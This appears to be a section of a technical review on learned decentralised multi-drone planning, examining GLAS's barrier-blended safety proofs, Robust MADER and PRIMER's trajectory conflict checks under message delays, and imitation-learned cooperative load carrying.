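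To train GLAS, researchers ran the planner offline on about 200,000 random problems in an arena 8 m square, with 4, 8 or 16 robots and an obstacle density of 10 or 20 per cent. Every half second along each trajectory, they recorded the planner's action for each robot and what that robot could observe: the direction of its goal and the relative positions of robots and obstacles within its sensing radius. This gave 40 million observation-action pairs for single integrators. They used a separate set of 20 million for double integrators, whose observations also include relative velocities.

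GLAS uses a *deep set* to accept a varying number of neighbours. One small network processes each neighbour separately, the drone adds up the outputs, and a second network processes the sum. The sum has the same length for one neighbour as for six, and the order of the neighbours doesn't affect it. Another pair of networks does the same for obstacles, and a fifth combines the results with the goal direction. The five networks have only about 9,000 weights in total. Rivière and colleagues cap the input at the six nearest neighbours and the six nearest obstacles to speed up training and limit computing time in flight.

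Rivière and colleagues trained on separate sets of five million pairs to measure how much the missing information hampers imitation. With 4 robots and 10 per cent obstacles, the imitation loss on test data was about 1 per cent of the largest possible action. The loss was higher in denser scenes, where drones most need to avoid each other, and adding robots raised it more than adding obstacles did. Obstacles do not move, but a robot's best action also depends on where its neighbours are going, which the observation leaves out.

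### The barrier term and its weight

The command that the drone executes is

u = απ + (1 − α)b,

where π is the network's output, b is the safety controller's output and α is a weight between 0 and 1. For single integrators, all three commands are velocities.

The safety controller works with the gap s between the drone's surface and that of each neighbour or obstacle. It divides this gap by its value at the edge of the sensing radius, which gives a number h that is 1 at the edge and 0 at contact. It then adds up −log h over everything in range. The sum, ψ, is zero when nothing is near and grows without limit as any gap closes. The safety command is

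b = −k∇ψ,

where ∇ψ is the direction in which the drone's own motion would raise ψ fastest, and k is a positive gain. Each neighbour therefore contributes a push of k/s directly away from it. With k = 0.1 m²/s, a neighbour 0.2 m away pushes at 0.5 m/s, and one 0.05 m away pushes at 2 m/s.

As long as every h is above a chosen threshold, α is practically 1 and the drone follows the network. Once a neighbour or an obstacle comes closer than that, the drone is in what the proof calls the boundary layer, and the weight becomes

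α = (k − c)|∇ψ|² / (k|∇ψ|² + |∇ψ·π|),

where c is a second gain, smaller than k. Rivière and colleagues set c to zero in their simulations.

Suppose the network commands 0.5 m/s straight at a neighbour 0.2 m away, and the safety controller pushes back at 0.5 m/s. With c = 0, the network's weight α is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the two commands cancel and the drone stops. At a gap of 0.05 m, the push rises to 2 m/s and α rises to 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The commands still cancel, since 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. The network's weight rises as the drones get closer because a stronger push needs less weight to cancel the same command.

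If the network instead commands 0.3 m/s towards the neighbour and 0.4 m/s sideways, α at a gap of 0.2 m is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. The push cancels the approach, and the drone moves around its neighbour at 0.25 m/s. When several neighbours surround a drone, their pushes can cancel each other. If the remaining push is only 0.01 m/s and the network commands 0.5 m/s against it, α falls to 0.02 and the drone practically stops, which keeps it safe but may leave it stuck.

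### The single-integrator proof

The proof shows that ψ stays finite, which rules out contact because ψ is infinite there. For a drone in the boundary layer, its own motion changes ψ at the rate ∇ψ·u. Inserting the blended command gives

∇ψ·u = −k|∇ψ|² + α(∇ψ·π + k|∇ψ|²).

The first term is the effect of b alone, which always lowers ψ. The second is the effect of giving the network some of the weight. The proof then assumes the worst about the network by replacing ∇ψ·π with its absolute value. The bracket becomes the denominator of α, so it cancels, and the result is

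∇ψ·u ≤ −c|∇ψ|².

The drone's motion therefore never raises ψ while the drone is in the layer. If c = 0, the motion may leave ψ unchanged, as in the head-on example.

This calculation does not depend on how the network was trained, so an untrained network, or even one that steers drones at their neighbours, would have the same guarantee. Separation comes entirely from b and the rule for α. Imitation only affects whether the drones reach their goals and how much effort they use.

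The proof has a gap for groups of three or more drones. It adds up the terms of all the drones, but the calculation above covers only the drones in the layer. A drone outside the layer still follows its network, and its term is positive whenever it moves towards another drone. Two identical drones on their own always enter the layer together, so the gap does not affect them. In a larger group, a third drone can raise the total while a pair is already close, and the proof does not bound this increase.

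### What the double-integrator proof adds

For a double integrator, the safety controller has to start braking before the velocity becomes dangerous. The second proof turns the old safety command, −k∇ψ, into a target velocity and keeps track of how far the actual velocity v is from it. Instead of ψ alone, it bounds

V = kψ + ½|v + k∇ψ|²,

added up over all the drones. This technique, which builds a controller for acceleration on top of one for velocity, is called *backstepping*. Since V is never smaller than kψ, contact is impossible as long as V is finite.

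The new b is an acceleration with three parts. One reduces the difference between the actual and the target velocity, another follows changes in the target velocity, and the third pushes directly away from neighbours. If b acts alone, V cannot rise. The formula for α again sets the network's share to keep the bound on dV/dt at or below −cV. The controller also needs the neighbours' relative velocities, because the target velocity changes as they move.

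Rivière and colleagues conclude that V shrinks exponentially, which would also give the drones some robustness to disturbances. This conclusion requires c to be positive. Their simulations use c = 0, for which the proof shows only that V does not grow. But if c is positive and a drone has stopped because its neighbours' pushes cancel, the formula can make α negative, and the command is no longer a blend.

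### Where real drones depart from the proof

The push b grows without limit near contact, but a drone's control is bounded. This isn't a problem for single integrators with c = 0, because the safety controller's share of the command, (1 − α)b, is never faster than the network's own command. Scaling the whole command down to fit a speed limit is also safe, because it cannot make a retreating drone approach.

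For double integrators the limit does matter. The theorem restricts only the drones' starting distances, so it covers two drones that are 0.5 m apart and flying at each other at 1.5 m/s. Each has 0.25 m in which to stop, which takes at least 4.5 m/s². Drones limited to 2 m/s² will collide, although the theorem guarantees that they won't. The proof holds only because it puts no limit on the acceleration b can command. To cover real drones, the theorem would need an extra condition that keeps them out of such states, like the braking bound in the previous section.

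A related problem in the single-integrator version is that α jumps when the drone enters the boundary layer. In the head-on example, the commanded velocity drops instantly from 0.5 m/s to zero. A drone that brakes at 2 m/s² travels another 6.25 cm, so two such drones close the gap between them by 12.5 cm. A thick enough boundary layer leaves room for this, but the theorem does not give the required thickness. The jump also means that GLAS does not preserve the smoothness of the planner's trajectories.

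A smaller jump occurs when a neighbour enters the sensing radius. ψ is continuous there, because −log h is zero at the edge, but its gradient is not. With k = 0.1 m²/s, a sensing radius of 2 m and a drone radius of 0.15 m, b jumps by 0.1/1.85, or about 0.05 m/s. This does not affect the single-integrator proof, which requires only that ψ be continuous. In the double-integrator proof, the target velocity jumps, so V jumps too, and it jumps upwards if the drone is flying towards the new neighbour. One such jump cannot make V infinite, but it can raise V above its starting value, which the proof does not account for.

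*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) removes this jump by also requiring the barrier function's gradient with respect to a neighbour to be zero at the sensing radius, so that each neighbour's influence fades in gradually. The barrier function is itself a neural network, and in the paper's tests it learned to meet this condition without a specific training signal. The safety theorem applies only if the barrier inequality holds in every state, but training checks it only in sampled states.

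Both GLAS proofs also assume that the drone updates its command continuously. In flight, GLAS updates it 40 times a second. Two drones approaching each other at 1 m/s each get 5 cm closer between updates, which a reasonable boundary layer can absorb. With updates every 0.1 s, they would get 20 cm closer.

Tsukamoto, Rivière and colleagues (2023), in *CaRT*, show that a safety controller built on the same logarithmic function can fail when it updates too slowly. They simulated one robot with five obstacles and an update every 0.1 s. The controller worked under very small disturbances, but when the disturbances were a thousand times larger, it issued very large commands and the robot broke the safety distance. Updating every 0.01 s prevented this, but the robot then took longer to reach its target because the safety commands dominated its motion.

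The cap of six neighbours does not by itself invalidate the proof, because in the paper's equations it applies only to the network's input, while b and α use everything within the sensing radius. The software on the drone has to do the same. If it computed b from the shortened list, the guarantee would cover only the neighbours on that list, and the previous section showed that six neighbours can all lie within a short distance of the drone.

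### What imitation contributed

Since b maintains separation, the experiments mainly test whether imitation helps robots reach their goals. Rivière and colleagues ran 100 test problems with 2 to 32 robots in the same 8 m arena, and counted a robot as successful if it reached its goal without a collision.

The main baseline for GLAS on single integrators was ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a standard method that involves no learning. For each neighbour, an ORCA robot works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. If the current relative velocity is one of them, the robot finds the smallest change that would avoid the collision and makes half of it, assuming the neighbour will make the other half. The robot then chooses the velocity that satisfies this rule for all neighbours and is closest to its preferred velocity, which usually points straight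 towards its goal. ORCA needs the neighbours' velocities as well as their positions, whereas the single-integrator version of GLAS needs only positions.

With 2 to 16 robots, GLAS solved almost every case, and its success rate was about 20 per cent higher than ORCA's. To find out whether the network was responsible, Rivière and colleagues replaced it with a command that heads straight for the goal and kept the safety controller. This "barrier" variant did about as well as ORCA, so the improvement came from imitating the planner. However, ORCA used the least control effort.

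Rivière and colleagues also compared two ways of training the network. The first trains it to match the planner's action directly, while the second applies the loss to the blended command u, so that the network learns to work with the safety controller. The second method is possible because b and α are explicit formulas that gradients can pass through. Training on the blended command reduced the control effort, by up to about 6 per cent for double integrators. In scenes with more robots than the training data, it did worse than direct training for single integrators but better for double integrators, a difference they do not explain.

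For double integrators, Rivière and colleagues compared GLAS only with the barrier variant. GLAS did 15 to 20 per cent better with 2 to 16 robots. With 32 robots, about one for every 2 m², the barrier variant did better, so the imitated part of the policy made the result worse. The training data contained no more than 16 robots, so the network was operating outside that range. Rivière and colleagues also suspect that robots in such a crowd push each other out of dead ends by accident, which helps the barrier variant.

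The best sensing radius depended on the amount of training data. With 30 million data points and 20 per cent obstacles, it was 8 m. In a shorter version of the paper, Rivière and colleagues add that it was only about 2 m with 300,000 data points. A network trained on little data cannot make good use of distant objects, and including them in its input can even worsen its performance. The arena was also 8 m wide, so the best policy was hardly local. Most robots had almost the whole scene within range, although their networks still received only the six nearest neighbours.

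### Flights and an independent test

Rivière and colleagues flew the double-integrator version on up to 12 Crazyflie quadrotors, in three scenarios with up to three obstacles. In one scenario, the drones swapped places through a narrow corridor, which is difficult for decentralised methods. The policy ran on each drone's own processor and took 3.4 milliseconds with one neighbour and 5 milliseconds with three. A motion-capture system supplied the positions.

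The drone used the blended acceleration to simulate a double integrator a short time ahead, and a second controller tracked the simulated position and velocity. The proof therefore applies to the simulated drone, and the real one needs an extra margin for tracking error. The flights show that GLAS can run on a very small processor, but Rivière and colleagues report no collision rate or closest distances for them, so the flights give little indication of how large that margin has to be.

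Huang and colleagues tested GLAS with eight robots at 20 per cent obstacle density in a simulator with full quadrotor dynamics. A quarter of the robots collided under GLAS, compared with 3 per cent under the team's own reinforcement-learning policy and 1 per cent under safety barrier certificates, a method that computes safe accelerations with control barrier functions.

These collisions do not contradict the theorem. Huang and colleagues used a version of GLAS that outputs velocities, which a separate controller converted into thrusts. The single-integrator proof for this version relies on sudden stops that a quadrotor cannot make, and that mismatch probably explains many of the collisions. The test was also harder for GLAS in one respect, because its robots stayed at one height while the others could avoid each other vertically. The result shows that a proof for the wrong dynamics gives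 little protection in practice, though the double-integrator version might have done better.

### Later work on blending

*CaRT*, the most direct successor to GLAS, starts from a policy trained in the same way but replaces the blend with a safety filter and adds a second controller. The filter computes a safe trajectory as if there were no disturbances, and the second controller keeps the robot close to that trajectory when there are. In 50 simulated manoeuvres with ten spacecraft, the filter alone succeeded 94 per cent of the time under small disturbances, while the filter and second controller together succeeded every time under disturbances five times as large. For random disturbances, however, Tsukamoto and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the probability of being safe at any given time. They also set no limit on the control inputs.

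Two other lines of work deal with those limits. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) includes them in the definition of the safe set, for robots with a limited sensing radius. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the blend but replaces b with a backup manoeuvre that the vehicle can perform. The controller simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and calculates the smallest safety margin along it. As the margin shrinks, the weight moves smoothly from the pilot's command to the backup, which has full control when the margin reaches zero. The blended command stays within the vehicle's limits if both original commands do and the set of allowed commands is convex.

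They flew this system on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. It completed all 14 tests, although in one of them the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. In earlier work, a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h stopped before crossing a virtual fence. That fence was fixed, whereas in a swarm the margin along a backup manoeuvre also depends on what the neighbours do in the meantime. The drones would therefore need a shared rule, such as the separate stopping regions in Studt and Schildbach's controller.

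Even with better limits, blending two controllers that command opposite actions may produce a useless average. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, simulated a double integrator whose main controller accelerates towards a boundary while the backup brakes. The blended command kept the vehicle safe but made it oscillate at the boundary. They removed the oscillation by calculating, at each moment, the smallest backup weight that satisfies the barrier conditions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reject blending for similar reasons, arguing that it is hard to certify and can create unintended resting points. They prefer to switch completely to a verified controller when necessary. GLAS has such resting points, for example where the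 two drones stop in front of each other.

Researchers still train networks through the blend. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning, with a weight that shifts the blend smoothly towards a safe action as risk rises. By contrast, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) removes the safety layer before flight, and its drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

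## PRIMER: learned trajectories passed through the planner's conflict check

GLAS changes the network's command when a neighbour comes close. *PRIMER* (Kondo, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) leaves the network's output unchanged but allows the drone to reject it. The network proposes a complete trajectory, and the drone compares it with the trajectories the other drones have announced. If it conflicts with any of them, the drone stays on the trajectory it is already flying. The comparison follows Robust MADER, a trajectory-sharing protocol the same laboratory developed for optimisation-based planners. Any guarantee that the drones stay apart comes from this protocol, not from the network.

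### Keeping the old trajectory

Tordesillas and How (2020), in *MADER*, designed the original conflict check for drones that replan independently, without taking turns. A drone *commits* to a trajectory when it starts to follow it and sends it to the others. To replan, it optimises a new trajectory that avoids every committed trajectory it has received, obeys hard limits on speed and acceleration, and ends at a standstill. This takes about 0.2 seconds, and other drones may commit to new trajectories in the meantime. The drone therefore checks its new trajectory against any that arrived during the optimisation. It commits if it finds no conflict and no other trajectory arrived during the check.

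The drone keeps its old trajectory if the check finds a conflict, the solver finds no solution, or the solver runs out of time. This is safe because the old trajectory was free of conflicts when the drone committed to it, and every drone that has replanned since has had to avoid it. If the drone reaches the end of that trajectory, it hovers there and the others plan around it.

This form of recursive feasibility differs from the one in Park and colleagues' planner, where the old plan guarantees that the solver has a solution. In MADER, the solver may fail, and the drone then flies the old plan. The argument covers only drones that follow the protocol, so an obstacle that moves on its own can still fly into a hovering drone.

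Tordesillas and How assume that messages arrive without delay. If drone A commits to a trajectory and broadcasts it, but drone B commits to a crossing one before the message arrives, the two collide even though each checked every trajectory it had received. In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle. With MADER, the share of runs without a collision fell from 95 per cent with no added delay to 70 per cent with a delay of 300 milliseconds. Some runs had collisions even with no added delay because the simulation computer itself delayed some messages.

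### Announcing a trajectory before committing to it

Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MADER*, a shorter and earlier paper on the same protocol, replaced the last look with a waiting period. Each drone now repeats five steps:

1. Optimise a trajectory that avoids every trajectory in memory.
2. Check it against those that arrived during the optimisation, and start again if there is a conflict.
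3. Publish it as a proposal, while still flying the old trajectory.
4. Wait for a fixed time W and compare the proposal with every trajectory that arrives.
5. If no conflict has appeared when the wait ends, commit to the proposal. At the first conflict, drop it and keep the old trajectory. Broadcast the outcome either way.

The other drones do not know which of the two trajectories the drone will fly, so they avoid both until the second broadcast arrives. This takes up more airspace and makes the drones more cautious.

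The protocol prevents collisions if W is at least as long as the longest possible message delay. The 2023 paper proves this by checking twelve combinations of when one drone publishes and when the other receives the message. In the core argument, drones A and B publish conflicting proposals, and A publishes first. B waits at least W after publishing before it commits. A's message takes at most W to arrive, so B receives it by the time it would commit and drops its own proposal.

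At most one of two conflicting proposals can therefore be kept. The drone that drops its proposal keeps its old trajectory, which the other drone has already avoided by the same argument. If all drones start with compatible trajectories, such as hovering apart, their trajectories remain compatible after every replan. The argument applies to each pair separately, so it covers a team of any size.

The second step is meant to stop drones from publishing proposals that are already hopeless. It isn't needed for safety. When Kondo and colleagues left it out, the drones still didn't collide, but they stopped more often and took longer to arrive.

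### Two drones and one late message

Suppose the wait is 100 milliseconds. Drone A publishes a proposal at time 0, and at 60 milliseconds drone B publishes one that crosses it. B's message takes 70 milliseconds to reach A. The table shows what happens if A's message takes 80 milliseconds to reach B, which is within the bound, and if it takes 180.

| Time (ms) | A's message takes 80 ms | A's message takes 180 ms |
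|---|---|---|
| 0 | A publishes its proposal | A publishes its proposal |
| 60 | B publishes its proposal | B publishes its proposal |
| 80 | B receives A's proposal and drops its own | |
| 100 | A commits | A commits |
| 130 | A receives B's proposal, which B has already dropped | A receives B's proposal, too late |
| 160 | B is still on its old trajectory | B commits to the crossing trajectory |
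| 180 | | B receives A's proposal, too late |

In the second case, each drone has the other's trajectory by 180 milliseconds and can try to replan. They may well succeed, but the fallback no longer works, because a drone that finds no new trajectory in time is on a collision course.

One late message is not always enough to cause this. In the example, it happens only if A's message takes more than 160 milliseconds and B's takes more than 40. In general, both drones can commit to conflicting proposals only if the two delays add up to more than 2W. So a network that occasionally exceeds the bound will rarely produce a conflict, though the theorem no longer rules one out.

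If both messages arrive before either wait ends, both drones drop their proposals. This happened in a flight by Kondo and colleagues, where two drones published conflicting trajectories 10 milliseconds apart. The outcome was safe, but only one drone needed to drop its proposal.

### Late and lost messages in tests

When the wait was longer than the longest delay, the ten simulated drones did not collide in any of the 100 runs at each of five delay settings, from 0 to 300 milliseconds. At most 1 per cent of runs ended in a deadlock, where drones block each other permanently.

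The wait slows the drones down. Kondo and colleagues compared two wait lengths with an added delay of 100 milliseconds. With a wait of 200 milliseconds, longer than every delay they measured, the drones took 10.4 seconds on average to arrive and stopped 1.75 times. With a wait of 105 milliseconds, longer than about three quarters of the delays, they took 7.3 seconds and hardly ever stopped. The shorter wait produced no collisions either, in 300 runs across three delay settings. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent of runs, so this result is good evidence of safety but much weaker than the theorem.

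The hardware flights also relied on a short wait, of 50 milliseconds. Kondo and colleagues flew Robust MADER 17 times, with up to six drones planning entirely on board. In most of the flights, the drones communicated directly over a wireless mesh, which delayed messages by 50 milliseconds on average and by 483 at worst. The delays exceeded the wait about a quarter of the time. None of the drones collided. In five flights with plain MADER, a separate safety system had to intervene in seven potential collisions. Robust MADER did better in this comparison, but most of its flights did not meet the conditions of its proof.

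Those conditions also exclude lost messages, since a message that never arrives exceeds any bound on delay. In three flights, a hardware fault prevented one of the six drones from publishing anything. That drone still received the others' trajectories and avoided them, and there were no collisions. But the others never received its trajectory, so at any time one of them could have proposed a new trajectory that crossed it. If two drones had had this fault, neither could have avoided the other. The order of messages also matters, because a drone deletes a neighbour's earlier trajectories when it receives a committed one. A delayed message from one round could therefore erase a newer proposal unless the software checks the time stamps.

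*DREAM* (Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, 2023) uses a protocol that tolerates lost messages. Each drone senses its teammates and continually computes a plane that separates it from each of them. Both drones in a pair use the same formula, so they get the same plane without exchanging a message. A drone's new trajectory has to stay on its own side of all the planes computed since the teammate's last reported replan. Each report allows the drone to discard older planes, so if a report is lost, the drone keeps planes it no longer needs, which reduces its room to manoeuvre but does not make it less safe.

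This protocol needs no bound on delay, but it needs accurate sensing of every teammate. It also enforces the planes only at sampled times, and *DREAM*'s planner minimises violations when it cannot avoid them all. *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) also relies on penalties, but adjusts their weights based on observed delays, which raised the success rate in its experiments.

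### Drones out of communication range

Robust MADER's guarantee does not extend to a drone outside communication range. In the mesh flights, every drone could communicate directly with every other. Two drones that can't communicate may commit to crossing trajectories, just as they may when messages are lost. When they come into range, each receives the other's trajectory only with the next broadcast, which may be too late to avoid a collision.

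MADER keeps each new trajectory inside a sphere, with a radius of 4 to 4.5 m in the simulations, so a drone needs only the other drones' trajectories that pass through its own sphere. However, if it receives none, it cannot tell whether the sphere is empty or a neighbour is out of range.

Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, calculate how far messages must reach to settle this. Suppose every committed trajectory stays within a distance R of its starting point for ever, including the final stop or holding pattern. If two such trajectories come closer than the minimum separation D, their starting points are less than 2R + D apart. The drone that planned first may have moved by up to R before the second one plans, so at that moment the drones are less than 3R + D apart. A communication range of

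3R + D

is therefore enough. Any drone beyond it cannot cause a conflict before the next replan. With MADER's radius of 4.5 m and a separation of 0.3 m, the range would have to be about 14 m.

The rule also limits speed, because each trajectory must leave room to stop within R. A drone that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from 4.2 m/s. Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles moving at constant speed in a plane. They ran each scenario five times, and no vehicles broke the minimum separation. In the largest scenario, 3 per cent of the vehicles got stuck and did not arrive.

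R3R assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two neighbours replan at the same moment. Robust MADER allows delays but assumes that all drones are in communication range. Vielmetti and colleagues suggest using Robust MADER's checks to relax R3R's ban on simultaneous replanning. However, a real swarm has both limited range and delays, and neither proof covers that combination.

### From PARM* to PRIMER

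PRIMER's teacher plans for drones that detect obstacles with a camera, so it has to choose where the drone points as well as where it flies. PARM, the simpler of the paper's two planners, optimises position and heading to produce a trajectory that keeps obstacles in view, then passes it through Robust MADER's checks. PARM* also optimises the trajectory's duration, which gives better trajectories but takes more computation, often several seconds per replan.

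PRIMER is a neural network trained to reproduce PARM*'s trajectories. Its inputs are the drone's own state, the predicted trajectories of obstacles and the trajectories received from other drones. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item, compresses the trajectories into a fixed-length vector. Four layers of 1,024 neurons each then turn this vector and the drone's state into a trajectory for position and heading. The LSTM accepts a list of any length, so there is no neighbour cap, but its output, unlike the sum in GLAS, can depend on the order of the list.

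Kondo and colleagues trained the network with DAgger, among moving obstacles and other PRIMER-controlled drones. They gave heading error 70 times the weight of position error in the training loss because headings were harder to learn.

Imitation reduces the computation in PRIMER but not the information the drones need. Each drone must still receive the others' complete trajectories, as with PARM*. The drones also share their predictions of where obstacles will go.

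### What the check restores

An optimiser treats the other drones' trajectories as constraints, but Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks "do not inherently provide such guarantees". PRIMER's trajectories therefore go through the same steps as PARM*'s, including publishing the proposal and waiting. As with GLAS, the proof of separation holds even for an untrained network, because the drone would reject every conflicting trajectory and hover if none passed.

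The check only compares trajectories between drones, so it does not restore the teacher's other properties. Obstacle avoidance depends on the network, and the check does not test speed, acceleration or jerk. Leaving these untested can also undermine separation, because the proof assumes that each drone flies the trajectory it announced. If that trajectory requires more acceleration than the motors can deliver, the drone will leave it and may collide with a neighbour whose own trajectory avoids the announced one.

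The drone could easily test these limits before publishing its trajectory. In MADER's trajectory form, it only has to compare the velocity and acceleration control points with the limits, much as in Park and colleagues' planner. The form can also provide smoothness and the final stop. The starting position, velocity and acceleration determine the first three control points, and the last three coincide so that the drone comes to rest. If a network outputs only the points in between, its errors can't affect either property. Some trajectory forms enforce speed limits in a similar way, as a later case shows.

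The check also can't make the network propose a useful trajectory. If no proposal passes, the drone flies to the end of its committed trajectory and hovers. A fast network can try several times a second, but more attempts help only if they differ. If two drones hover in front of each other and nothing else moves, a deterministic network receives the same input each time and proposes the same conflicting trajectory. The drones are safe but stuck, like the pair that a safety filter stops head-on. An optimiser can get stuck too, but it searches directly for trajectories that avoid the ones it has received.

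Safety also depends on accurate positions. Two drones with conflict-free trajectories can still collide if one is half a metre from its estimated position. Kondo and colleagues cite such localisation errors as the motivation for planning with a camera, but the check compares the trajectories as announced. In the Robust MADER flights, a motion-capture system helped keep these errors small.

### Results with up to three drones

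With one drone and one moving obstacle, PRIMER took 0.80 milliseconds per plan and PARM* took 4,496, about 5,600 times as long. Both succeeded in every run and stayed within their limits. PRIMER's trajectories scored about 7 per cent worse than PARM*'s on the teacher's objective function.

In the next test, three drones swapped places across a circle of 3 m radius with two obstacles in it. The limits were 2 m/s for speed, 10 m/s² for acceleration and 30 m/s³ for jerk. PARM and PARM* each ran in two versions. One computed a single trajectory per replan, and the other computed six, from which the drone used the one with the lowest objective value.

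| Planner | Trajectories per replan | Time per replan (ms) | Success (%) | Violations of translational limits (%) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 1 | 728 | 100 | 3.2 | 25.7 |
| PARM | 6 | 1,415 | 100 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| PARM* | 1 | 1,839 | 60 | 0 | 8.5 |
| PARM* | 6 | 5,762 | 90 | 0 | 14.1 |
| PRIMER | 6 | 109 | 100 | 0.3 | 6.6 |

PRIMER took 109 milliseconds per replan, much longer than in the first test. It was 17 to 53 times as fast as PARM*, so the speed ratio of 5,600 does not hold for a team.

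PRIMER did better than its teacher, PARM*, because PARM*'s plans were out of date by the time they were ready. In the 5.8 seconds PARM* takes to plan, a drone flying at 2 m/s covers 11.5 m, nearly twice the distance across the circle. By then the other drones have committed to different trajectories, so the new plan often fails the check. PRIMER's drones also receive new trajectories while they plan, but planning takes only a tenth of a second, so these differ little from the previous ones. Under this protocol, a slightly worse trajectory that is ready in time is more useful than a nearly optimal one that the drone has to discard.

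Imitation did not fully preserve the kinodynamic limits, as PRIMER had a violation rate of 0.3 per cent while PARM* never broke them. However, PARM broke them in 3 to 8 per cent of cases here, and in 9 to 11 per cent with a single drone and two obstacles. Since an optimisation-based planner can break its limits in flight, the fair baseline for a network is the planner's measured violation rate.

All these results come from simulations on one desktop computer, with at most three drones. The success rates are all multiples of ten, which would be consistent with ten runs per row. If so, PRIMER's true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent despite its perfect score. The tests also did not vary the message delay, so the evidence that the protocol copes with delays comes from the earlier experiments with optimisation-based planners.

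### Messages without a final check

A network can also receive messages directly and learn how to use them. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, did this for wheeled robots on a flat floor. Each robot observes its goal and its nearest neighbour. It also sends the others a short vector, whose meaning the network learns during training, and uses an attention mechanism to combine the vectors it receives. The teacher, CADRL, is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that has access to every robot's state.

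The policy uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into a realistic sample step by step. Here, the sample is a short sequence of speeds and turns. The robot executes the first action, then adds some noise to the previous sequence and refines it for the next step. Because the method samples from a distribution, it can represent passing on both the left and the right, and avoids the useless average described earlier.

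With four robots, 97 per cent reached their goals without a collision. With eight, a number not used in training, 92 per cent did. The teacher achieved 100 per cent with four robots and 98 per cent with eight. In a version without messages, success with four robots dropped to 31 per cent. Missing information can't be the only reason, because a plain behaviour-cloned policy, also without messages, reached 62 per cent.

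Koirala and Campbell also switched off all messages for part of each run, which the policy had not been trained for. In their example runs, all four robots arrived safely with messages off for 50 or 75 per cent of the time, but only one did at 95 per cent. Over 50 runs per setting, success declined gradually as the interruptions increased.

When messages stop, this policy, like Robust MADER, falls back on its previous plan. In Robust MADER, that plan has passed a check and the other drones must avoid it, whereas here it is the network's last prediction and nothing requires the other robots to avoid it. This probably works well when the interruptions are short, but even with uninterrupted messages, 3 per cent of the robots collided. The policy also completed a four-robot swap on real hardware without any extra safety layer, in a single low-speed demonstration.

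*Learning Waypoints and Passage Events for Decentralized Multi-Quadrotor Trajectory Planning* (2026) similarly relies on training. Its networks take the neighbours' current relative positions as input, and the training objective penalises collisions between trajectories.

Before Koirala and Campbell's policy could use Robust MADER's check, each proposed action sequence would need a braking manoeuvre at the end, and the robots would have to exchange these complete trajectories alongside the learned messages. The policy plans only a few steps ahead, and its sequences don't have to end in a stop. A robot that rejected a new sequence would therefore soon run out of old actions and have nothing safe to do next.

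## Carrying a shared load: smooth trajectories without guaranteed separation

Drones that carry one load together can coordinate without messages, because each drone's pull moves the load and the others can observe the movement. In *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning*, Agarwal, Alonso-Mora and Sun (2025) trained policies to coordinate this way by imitating a planner. The policies kept the planner's smoothness but not its minimum separation.

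### The planner and its students

The teacher is the planner from *Agile and Cooperative Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Three 0.6 kg quadrotors lift a 1.4 kg load on 1 m cables. Ten times a second, one computer plans the next two seconds for the whole system, using the state of the load and every drone. The constraints cover thrust, cable tension and the distance between each pair of drones.

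Agarwal and colleagues set this distance to 1 m and call it a hard constraint. In Sun and colleagues' solver, however, all such constraints have slack variables, which let the solver exceed a limit, with a penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution. In practice, the teacher therefore only penalizes drones for getting too close, so it can't strictly guarantee separation either. In one demanding flight through a gap 0.8 m wide, it did keep the drones the required 0.8 m apart throughout.

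Each drone has its own copy of the student network. The inputs are the drone's motion, the position and orientation of the load, the two ends of the drone's own cable, a short history of all these, and the path the load should follow for the next two seconds. The student receives no information about the other drones. Agarwal and colleagues trained it in simulation with DAgger. Training the policy they flew took 80 minutes on a laptop.

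In real flights along a figure of eight, the load's typical position error was 0.38 m with the students and 0.17 m with the planner. Imitation saved no computing time with three drones, since a student took 27 ms per plan on a laptop GPU and the planner took about 15 ms on a CPU. But the planner's computing time grows steeply with the number of drones, while a student's stays the same. The flights were less decentralised than the policies allow, because all three students ran on one laptop and a motion-capture system supplied the positions.

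### Velocity as the derivative of position

A drone's flight controller follows a trajectory more accurately if it receives the desired velocity and acceleration as well as the position. If a network outputs all three as separate numbers, they can be inconsistent, and the controller can't follow them all. For example, the positions might advance by 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, which is 0.5 m/s, while the velocity output is 0.6 m/s.

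Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with a *decoder*, the last part of the network, that takes a time t as an extra input and outputs the position p(t). The software then differentiates the network itself:

v(t) = dp/dt and a(t) = d²p/dt².

To test this, they numerically differentiated each predicted position curve and compared the result with the predicted velocity. The average mismatch was 0.015 m/s for the new decoder, 0.081 m/s for an ordinary decoder and 0.016 m/s for the planner. The new decoder's mismatch comes from the numerical differentiation, because its velocity is the exact derivative of its position. The ordinary decoder's trajectories were also visibly jagged.

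This consistency comes from the architecture, so it holds for any input and even for an untrained network. It does require smooth activation functions, because a network built from straight-line pieces, such as a ReLU network, would have zero acceleration almost everywhere. The decoder outputs the drone's rotation rates separately, and nothing constrains them to match the trajectory, although a quadrotor has to rotate to change its acceleration.

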